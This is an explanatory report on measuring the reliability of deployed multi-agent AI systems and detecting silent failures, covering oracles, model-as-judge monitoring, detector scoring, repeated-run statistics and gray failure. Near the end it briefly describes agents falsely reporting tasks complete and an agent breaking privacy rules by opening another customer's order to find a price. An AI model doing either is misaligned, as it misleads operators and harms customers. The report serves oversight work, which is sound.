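# Reliability Estimation and Silent Failure Detection in Deployed Multi-Agent AI Systems

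## Multi-agent AI systems and what their operators can see

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents divide a task. An agent here is a large language model (a program that generates text from text) that has instructions and tools and chooses its own next steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, review code and prepare insurance paperwork, and some now run them in teams. Reliability estimation means trying to work out how often each agent in a team gets its task right. Silent failure detection means looking for tasks that went wrong without any signal that the operators acted on. The two are related because a language model that has made a mistake often still produces fluent, well-formed text, which the next agent takes as its input.

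Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, the system carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. A program around the model, called the harness, runs this loop and turns the model's text into actions. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies tools such as a database search. Their definition of an agent excludes a model that answers a single prompt without such a loop.

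### One task through a team of four

A computer parts shop, for example, might run a team of four agents. A customer writes to ask whether a new Vortex Labs graphics card would fit the PC she bought last year, and how much the card costs.

1. The orchestrator, which is the agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, breaks the request into research, writing and checking. It sends the first part to the researcher. This transfer is a handoff: a message with the subtask and whatever background the sender includes.
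2. The researcher calls a search tool and finds the customer's old order. It then searches the product catalogue for the brand "Vortex Labs". The catalogue spells the name as one word, so the search runs correctly and returns nothing. The researcher passes on a note that the shop does not carry the brand.
3. The writer turns the note into a polite reply and suggests looking at other brands.
4. The checker compares the reply with the note, finds that they agree, and approves it. The orchestrator marks the task as complete.

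Every tool call returned a valid response and every agent finished its part, but the customer now believes the shop does not sell a card that it has in stock.

The team in this example is invented, but its error comes from a real test. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes single agents handling 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online retailer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max all made the right sequence of tool calls, got the empty result because of the space in the brand name, and reported that the retailer did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result and searched again by product name. The best model in the test, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. That figure dates from December 2025 and comes from a simulation, so the kind of error is more useful here than the failure rate, which is a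 poor guide to how a current model performs in a real shop.

The evidence of the mistake is in the trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and handoffs in one run. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes how tracing tools such as LangSmith store the input, output, latency and token use of each model call. (Tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text.) A line somewhere in the shop's trace records a search with zero results. But plenty of correct runs also contain empty searches, and only a reader who knows how the catalogue spells the brand would suspect this one. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026), which traces a three-agent team that answers questions, notes that failures in such teams "can be semantic rather than exceptional". An exception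 is an error that interrupts a program, whereas in a semantic failure the program keeps running and only the meaning of its output is wrong. Failures in agent teams also often spread over long traces, and *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes them as difficult to locate by manual inspection alone.

### What shows up on the dashboard

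Errors are the easiest thing for operators to see. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses monitoring data from real deployments at more than a thousand of the company's customers. In February 2026, 5% of model calls returned an error, and in March 2% did. Rate limits, where a provider refuses calls beyond a quota, caused 60% of the February errors and almost a third of the March errors. These error rates don't measure whether the remaining calls returned correct answers. They are also calculated per call, and since a task usually takes many calls, one that fails and then succeeds on a retry may do no harm.

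Operators can see latency and token use just as easily, but these measures can mislead. A long, expensive run may mean that an agent is repeating the same steps. The shop's run looks efficient on a dashboard because it was short and cheap, but that was only because the researcher agent stopped early, after one search.

Operators can also see when an agent reports a task as complete and how much work it delivers. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a benchmark of agents in public services, includes a procurement case in which an institution chose among ten models. The ranking by amount of work produced reversed when the institution checked the outcomes against the records. It picked one of the least productive models, because none of the files that model wrote in the test contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate.

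Operators still have user complaints, and practitioners rely on them heavily. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), 17 participants collected feedback from users, through thumbs-up buttons or screenshots of frustrating moments, while 13 had tried automated tests, which practitioners often described as "bordering on useless". *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers a single agent system in production, whose operators spent half an hour a week looking at its output as a user would. These reviews kept catching more problems than their automated checks did. Users can only complain if they can tell that something is wrong, though, and the shop's customer has no reason to doubt what she was told.

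Many more organisations monitor their agents than evaluate them. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey with 1,340 responses from late 2025, found that 89% of organisations had some monitoring for their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Only 52.4% tested agents on a fixed set of tasks, and 37.3% scored live runs. Among organisations with agents in production, 44.8% scored live runs and 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tracing software, so its respondents probably monitor more than most.

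### The oracle, and why it is usually missing

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a run succeeded. For an agent that issues refunds, the oracle can be the state of the payments database after the run. For the shop's reply, it is a person who checks the catalogue.

Code is the easiest output to check, since a machine can compile it and run tests. Yet *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports, from interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, that tests and static analysis caught particular faults but could not establish that the code did what its developers intended. Checks are weaker outside programming. Reid and colleagues point out that legal work needs the judgment of a qualified practitioner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance system whose developers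 learn of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

An expert can serve as the oracle, but checking every request can cancel most of the savings from using agents. If a team of agents handles 1,000 requests a day and each check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes 167 hours of expert work a day, or about 21 people working full time.

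So operators look for a substitute, most often a second language model that grades the output of the first, which developers call a model as judge. All the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues that used one also had people check its work. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample matters most because it is the only part of this arrangement that can reveal what the judge wrongly approved. The operators in *When Errors Become Narratives* built a judge that ran daily and found real faults, including two in itself, but at one point it reported that a complete text was truncated. Ritchie and colleagues also used a model as judge, with detailed rubrics written by people, so any errors the judge made affect their 40% figure.

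### Four ways to score a detector

A detector is any rule, model or statistic that marks runs as suspect. Suppose that a team completes 1,000 runs, an expert checks every one, and 100 prove to have failed. A detector has meanwhile flagged 105 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Successful runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector flags, which in the table is 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that it wrongly flags, which is 45 of 900, or 5%. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common failures are. In the table, 57% of the flagged runs had failed. If the same detector monitored an agent that fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, it would flag 12 failures and 49 successful runs, so about 80% of its flags would be false alarms.

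Most detectors give each run a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the cut-off for flagging a run. A lower cut-off catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes how well the scores rank runs across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. For example, suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

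Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If a model rates 100 answers as 90% likely to be correct, about 90 of them should be; if only 70 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every suspicion score in the example above leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but makes any previously correct probabilities wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. Giving every run in the table the same 10% chance of failure makes the scores perfectly calibrated, but they don't help an operator decide which run to inspect, and the AUROC is 0.5.

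All of these measures need an oracle, and sensitivity needs one for unflagged runs. An operator who checks only the 105 flagged runs will find 60 failures and miss the other 40.

### How organisations run agents today

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of agents in real use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then restricted the main survey analysis to 86 systems in production or pilot use. They recruited respondents through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, which favours people already keen on agents. Most respondents who gave their role were engineers. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 14 had a system in full production, and 15 worked at late-stage or mature organisations.

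Two of the study's headline figures are that 68% of systems run at most ten steps before a human steps in, and that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Every question was optional, so the bases are much smaller than 306 or even 86:

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before human input | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| At most four steps before human input | 47% | 60 survey responses |
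| Human checking among the methods in use | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Model as judge among the methods in use | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| More than one model used on a task | 59% | 22 survey responses |
| No benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The step figure is reasonably well supported, but the one on human evaluation is stated more strongly than the survey question justifies. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, and 23 of 31 ticked a form of human checking. They were not asked which method they relied on most, so "primarily" is based on the interviews and the overlap between methods. Even if the sample had been random, 23 of 31 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues advise treating the results as qualitative evidence rather than as fixed estimates of prevalence.

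The questionnaire had no question about whether a system was multi-agent, so the number of multi-agent systems among the 86 is unknown. The 59% that combine several models cannot be used as an estimate. A voice assistant may pair a language model with a speech model and still be one agent, and all four agents in the shop could run on the same model.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey in 2026, but later sources cover parts of it and broadly agree on human checking. LangChain's survey, which closed five weeks after Pan and colleagues' questionnaire, put human review at 59.8% and models as judges at 53.3%. A survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace found that humans verify 69% of agents' decisions, but this is a vendor's figure, taken second hand from *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), and it counts decisions instead of teams. In the study by Alvanakis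 Apostolou and colleagues, every company that gave agents bounded tasks of their own kept a human as verifier. None of these sources updates the ten-step figure. Models have improved quickly since 2025, so teams may well have loosened the limit.

There is less evidence on teams of agents. Datadog found that 59% of requests to agent applications made only a single service call and 18% made three or more, and concluded that agents are "still largely monolithic". Service calls are a rough proxy for the number of agents, since several agents can run inside one service. Of the 12 companies in the interview study, one used multi-agent pipelines in products for clients, a second ran multi-agent code review, and a third had only experimented with multi-agent risk assessment. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* says that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage workflows, but a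 single agent can work through many stages. Nobody has a good count of multi-agent systems in production, but they were probably a minority in early 2026.

Most of what is known about real deployments therefore concerns agents that people watch closely. It may not apply to a team like the shop's, where a person would see at most the final reply and never the researcher's note behind it. The shop's operator needs to find out how often each agent fails on the work it actually receives, which of those failures no one notices, and when the evidence about the researcher is good enough to justify giving its searches to another agent.

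## Measuring the reliability of a single agent

The shop's operator wants to know how often the researcher gets its searches wrong. Reliability engineers express this as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that an agent fails on one task drawn from its real workload. A demand is one complete task, such as a request to look up a graphics card. The operational profile describes this workload. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution over the types of demand that users place on the software. The researcher's profile might be 90% searches by product name and 10% searches by brand.

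An agent's measured failure rate depends on what the operator counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure, and counts it as a success when an agent notices a gap in its evidence and passes the task to a person. An operator who checks only whether the final answer is correct would score both cases the opposite way and get a different failure rate from the same runs.

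People often confuse reliability with three other quantities. Average accuracy is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent gets right, counting tasks equally whether they are rare or common in real use. Capability is what an agent can do at its best, for example whether it solves a task at least once in several attempts. Availability is the share of time in which a service responds, whether or not the response is correct, so the researcher was fully available even when it told the writer that the shop did not carry Vortex Labs cards.

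### The same agent on a different mix of tasks

Suppose the researcher fails 2% of searches by product name and 20% of searches by brand. In a normal week, one search in ten is by brand. Then a manufacturer runs an advertising campaign, and the share rises to four in ten:

| | Failure rate | Share in a normal week | Share during the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches by product name | 2% | 90% | 60% |
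| Searches by brand | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | | 3.8% | 9.2% |

The overall failure rate is the sum of each search type's failure rate times its share of searches. It more than doubles during the campaign, although the agent handles each type of search exactly as well as before. Degradation means a lasting rise in failures on comparable tasks, so this agent has not degraded. Replacing it would be a mistake if the alternative were no better at brand searches.

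The same arithmetic applies to real failure counts. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, gave three models saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and asked for the official hazard statements of nine substances. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed none of 18 runs on substances with one statement and 7 of 69 runs on substances with several. The researchers assumed a workload in which 80% of substances have several statements, which gives an overall failure rate of about 8%. If only 20% had several, the same counts would give 2%.

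In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can apply the classical definition to AI agents yet. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed mix of tasks to average over. This is a fair description of a general assistant, but it is less convincing for the shop's researcher, which handles a few kinds of search and leaves a log from which the operator can count how often each kind occurs.

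### Twelve metrics from Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, instead measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour. They looked at what engineers test for in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and sorted twelve metrics into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
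| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of successful runs, *p*. The score is

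outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs on a task scores 0.64 for that task, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in only 10% of its runs also scores 0.64, because it fails just as consistently. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, which makes the scores slightly too high. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so a task with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

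Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without artificial tool failures:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1

If faults lower an agent's accuracy from 80% to 76%, it scores 0.95. An agent that drops from 20% to 19% gets the same score.

The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues turn it round so that higher is better:

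Brier score = 1 − average over all tasks of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that says it is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harm comes from rare events, which an average would hide. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100, with the maximum severity of 1, would score 0.99 for safety. If its other three dimensions averaged 0.80, including safety as a fourth would raise its overall score to about 0.85. The researchers therefore report safety separately and recommend treating it as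 a hard limit.

### How 15 models scored

The study uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

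| Maker | Released in 2024 | Released in 2025 | Released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1 | GPT-5.2 in two settings | GPT-5.5 |
| Google | none | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

Eleven of the 15 models were already out of date when the final paper appeared, because the test also included a newer model from the same maker. Newer models have since replaced the other four (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7). The scores therefore show a trend up to mid-2026 but are little help in choosing a model now.

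Accuracy rose steadily over the two years that the models span, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in the tracker. Agents tend to choose similar types of action each time but vary the order, and small models often match or beat large ones. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' summary of an early version, gave a lower range of 30% to 75%. That version used a faulty formula that scored any task zero if its runs disagreed at all. The researchers have corrected the results, although Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old formula.

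Most models score close to 1 when tools fail or data formats change. Scores vary more when instructions are reworded, from 0.76 to 0.96. The tool-fault scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent itself has to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls. The test injects a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the software around the agent retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%.

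Calibration has improved, most clearly in Claude models. Agents' ability to predict which tasks they will fail has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so their stated confidence is of limited use as an early warning. The tracker's Brier scores are also worse than they look, since 12 of the 15 agents would have scored better by giving their own average accuracy as their confidence on every task.

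In the safety results, the newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. GPT-4o judged the violations, and the researchers list human validation of those judgments as future work.

The main finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy, depends heavily on how Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton define reliability. Their metrics leave out, by design, most of the improvement in how often agents fail. The agent at the bottom of the tracker fails 83.3% of its benchmark tasks, while the agents at the top fail about 20%. Yet the bottom agent has an overall reliability score of 0.69, compared with around 0.85 for the top agents, and it has the fifth-best outcome consistency and a perfect score for fault robustness.

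Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection well by pointing out that two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same 10% of tasks, its operator can find those tasks and send them elsewhere, which isn't possible if it fails on a random 10%. An operator needs the failure rate to decide whether an agent is good enough, and the consistency metrics to decide how to handle the remaining failures.

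A model's scores also vary by task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The shop's operator could infer little about product searches from either number.

### Succeeding every time

Repeated-success scoring measures whether an agent can complete the same task several times in a row. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes three metrics. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed.

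If an agent succeeds on 90% of single runs (pass@1) and its runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds on all of eight runs (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Repeated runs of one task are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also has a pass@1 of 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when repeated runs share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task or a common prompt, the all-success rate is higher than the independence formula predicts. A pass@1 of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 between 43% and 90%.

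In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. They checked the final state of the databases.

| Model | Success on one run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, and it completed almost half the tasks in all 20 runs. If every run had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would do so on only about 0.03% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated on the tasks it did not always complete. Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its results were mixed on 78%. Claude Opus 5 leads by 15 percentage points in single-run success rate and by 37 points in the share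 of tasks solved in all 20 runs.

The all-success rate becomes hard to interpret with fewer tasks. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the share of tasks completed all eight times ranged from 0% to 32% across models. The model with 0% had solved 19 of the 25 tasks at least once. Even if that model could reliably complete 10% of such tasks, a sample of 25 would include none of the tasks it could reliably complete about 7% of the time.

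*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats success on one run as a measure of capability and success on every run as a measure of reliability. That makes sense for a job that an agent repeats every night, but it is misleading for the shop, where each customer asks her question once. She cares about the chance that this one run succeeds, which is pass@1 weighted by the shop's real mix of tasks. For the shop, the 43% is the chance that an agent with a 90% success rate serves eight different customers in a row without a mistake.

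### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the operator tests the researcher on *n* randomly chosen tasks and finds no failures. The true failure probability *p* could still be above zero, since an agent with a small *p* will often get through a short test. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

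Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the operator can claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. Checking those runs takes 50 hours of expert work, at ten minutes per run. A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the operator would then need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to get back under 1%. Even an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

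The bound applies to the workload as a whole, and the bounds for rarer types of task are much looser. If a tenth of the 300 tasks are brand searches, the operator has only 30 clean runs on them, and their failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the oracle catches every failure. If it misses some, the true bound is higher.

### Why repeating a few tasks is not enough

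The 3/*n* bound does not apply to 300 runs made up of 30 tasks run ten times each, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent draws from the workload. Evaluators may repeat tasks this way to avoid the work of writing new ones and checking their answers.

In the chemical test, Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, which would give an upper bound of 3.3% on its error rate if the runs were independent. But the test contains only nine different tasks, and nine tasks without a mistake give an upper bound of 28%. Even that is optimistic, because the researchers chose the substances by hand rather than at random.

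The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed 30 of its 90 runs, and all 30 failures came from three substances that it got wrong ten times out of ten. The nine extra runs on each of those substances gave almost no information about how it would do on a new substance. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this and put the effective size of their whole test between 9 and 267 runs. When they repeated the analysis by substance, the upper end of their estimate for GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

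Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the trade-off. The variance of a measured success rate is

(variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

More runs per task shrink only the second term in the brackets, whereas more tasks shrink everything. In one of their examples, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its true success rate is 35%. Applied to that agent, the formula gives these standard errors:

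| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 9.5 points |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 5.8 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 3.0 points |

With only 25 tasks, the error would never fall below 5.2 points, no matter how many times the operator ran each one. An operator who can do 250 runs and wants to estimate a failure rate should therefore run 250 different tasks once each.

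Repeated runs are still useful for comparing two versions of an agent. Jarmak describes a test on five coding tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054. After three runs per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. She also cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many published improvements are no larger than that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, notes that related work too often relies on a single run.

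Pan, Hong and Xie argue that a reliability claim holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow requires new tests of whatever it affects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that institutions attach to each claim a list of the changes that would invalidate it. This is difficult for anyone who rents a model, since the provider may update it without notice. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, did not fix a dated version of GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a later user of the same model names may get different behaviour. An operator who changes the prompt every two weeks will rarely have 300 runs that are still valid.

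### When the input comes from another agent

All of these tests give an agent clean input. In a team, most agents work from what another agent wrote, so scores from isolated tests may be poor predictors of how they will perform.

The objection is largely right about existing benchmarks. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that an upstream agent may pass on a result that is "wrong but well formed". Their own test excludes this case because they gave the models saved copies of the correct web pages. In the full system, a research agent first has to find the page for a substance. If it finds the wrong one, a model that reads that page perfectly would still return the wrong hazards.

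The Princeton tests don't cover the problem either. About 90% of the injected faults are timeouts, error messages, rate limits or network failures, all of which are visible as failures. Empty results, like the one that misled the shop's researcher, make up 2%. Rabanser and colleagues list the spread of errors between agents as an open question.

A rough calculation shows how far an error rate measured in isolation can be off. Suppose the shop's writer makes a mistake in 2% of replies when its notes are correct, but 5% of the notes are wrong and the writer repeats the error in 95% of those cases. The share of wrong replies is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 95%, or about 6.7%, more than three times the rate measured in isolation.

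The definition of reliability can cover this case, because wrong notes are another type of demand in the writer's operational profile. The isolated score is still useful as the writer's failure rate on correct notes. It is also a lower limit on the writer's overall failure rate, provided the writer does no better on wrong notes. The operator still lacks the failure rate on wrong notes and the share of notes that are wrong. That share depends on the researcher, so it would change if the operator replaced the researcher and kept the same writer. Calculating the whole team's failure rate from such figures is a further step, because several agents may fail on the same task.

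The objection is much more serious for the checker. A test with only good replies can measure how often the checker raises a false alarm, but not how many errors it misses. A checker that approved everything could score perfectly on it.

Testing each agent on handoffs recorded from the real team, including some known to be wrong, solves this problem. An agent may do better on these than the calculation above assumes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, searched again when it received the misleading empty result in the retail test. But someone has to find the wrong handoffs before building such a test. Li and colleagues report that many failed runs in their benchmark ended normally after valid actions that changed the database, so neither the tool calls nor the final message showed that they had failed.

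## What makes a failure silent

A failure is silent when a system misses a task's goal without raising a signal that its operators act on. A loud failure raises an error, a timeout or another alert. The shop's reply about the Vortex Labs card was a silent failure, because the customer got a wrong answer and nobody at the shop had a reason to look into it. If the search tool had crashed instead, the customer might still not have received a correct answer, but the shop would have known about the problem.

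Whether a failure is silent depends on the people and checks around an agent as well as on the agent itself. Suppose the shop alerted an employee whenever a brand search returned nothing, and she looked up the brand by hand. The researcher would make the same mistake just as often, but it would no longer be silent. If the employee went on holiday and nobody took over her alerts, the failures would become silent again, although the software had not changed.

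### Gray failure in cloud computing

Engineers ran into this problem well before anyone deployed AI agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes it in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Cloud services defend well against crashes by switching to a spare component when one stops working. In Huang and colleagues' experience, though, most incidents come from components that keep running but work badly.

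A server typically shows that it is alive by sending a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the part of the server that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats still works, the monitor reports a healthy server and the users get no service. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch differential observability, and they define gray failure by it: at least one application that uses the system finds it unhealthy, while the system's own monitor finds it healthy. They distinguish four cases:

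| | Application sees no problem | Application sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees no problem | No failure | Gray failure |
| Monitor sees a problem | Early warning or false alarm | Crash or other visible failure |

In one Azure incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connections. Their heartbeats reached the monitor by a local route that did not use the external network, so the monitor did not detect the failure, and recovery started only when a user complained. In another incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug prevented the program that decided where to store data from detecting this. The program kept sending data until the server crashed. After a reboot, the server looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. When the service removed it, the remaining servers took on more work and began to fail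 in the same way.

Adding spare components can make gray failure worse. Suppose a network has *n* central switches, and one user request triggers *m* messages to other servers. The chance that the request passes through a particular switch is

1 − ((*n* − 1) ÷ *n*)ᵐ

If a request sends 50 messages, each through one of 16 switches chosen at random, it has a 96% chance of using any given switch at least once. One switch that silently drops some of its traffic will delay almost every request, and a network with more switches is more likely to contain a faulty one.

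The problem was still current seven years later, when Li and Huang (2024) presented case studies from Azure in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of a related fault, in which hardware keeps working but much more slowly than it should.

A gray failure is a lasting condition of a component, whereas a silent failure concerns a single task. If the shop's out-of-date catalogue index made the researcher fail one search in five for months, that would be a gray failure of the researcher, and each wrong answer that nobody noticed would be a silent failure. A search can also fail silently by chance, without any lasting fault.

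The table has a more serious gap when applied to agents. Huang and colleagues count no failure when neither the application nor the monitor detects a problem. That is reasonable for a network, because a program that waits too long for its data can measure the delay. But the shop's customer can't tell that the answer is wrong, so her case would fall in the "no failure" box. The definition for agents therefore needs an oracle to decide whether the task failed before anyone asks who noticed.

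### Hallucination, deception and ordinary error

An ordinary error is a wrong step, and many wrong steps do no harm, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from its empty search.

A hallucination is text from a language model that its input does not support. Hallucinations can be loud. For example, an agent that invents a file name gets an error when it tries to open the file. Silent failures can also happen without hallucination. If the shop's catalogue lists last month's price and the researcher copies it exactly, the customer gets a wrong price even though the researcher made nothing up.

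Deception usually means misleading someone because doing so serves some aim, so proving it requires evidence of why the agent acted as it did. To identify a silent failure, an investigator only has to compare the outcome with the goal and find out whether anyone responded. A false report that a task is complete can keep a failure silent whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

### Four cases that test the definition

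When an agent stops early and hands a task over to a person, the failure is silent if the handover doesn't reach someone who acts on it. Suppose the researcher agent writes, "I couldn't confirm whether we stock this brand. Please check." If a member of staff checks, nothing has failed silently. But if the agent tells the customer that a colleague will be in touch and no colleague receives the request, the failure is silent, even though the message was polite.

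A failure can also be silent when it is logged but nobody reads the log. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a program that could not find a configuration file and so ran without its filter. The program logged the switch, but no one read that line for five days. This counts as a silent failure because a record is a signal here only if somebody acts on it.

The same study includes an example that is harder to classify. An evening news digest failed two days in a row, and the operator received an alert that read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The digest failed because earlier jobs had used up a free quota, but three programs had each removed part of that explanation before the alert arrived. The study counts this failure as silent because the alert contained nothing useful. That is a broad use of the term, since an operator who receives even a vague alert can start to investigate. The study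 says others might classify two or three of its 22 incidents differently.

The third case is a correct answer that an agent reaches by a forbidden step. Suppose the researcher finds the right price by opening another customer's order, which breaks the shop's privacy rules. The customer gets a correct answer that doesn't show how the researcher found it. This is a success if the goal is only to give the right price, but a silent failure if the goal also includes following the privacy rules.

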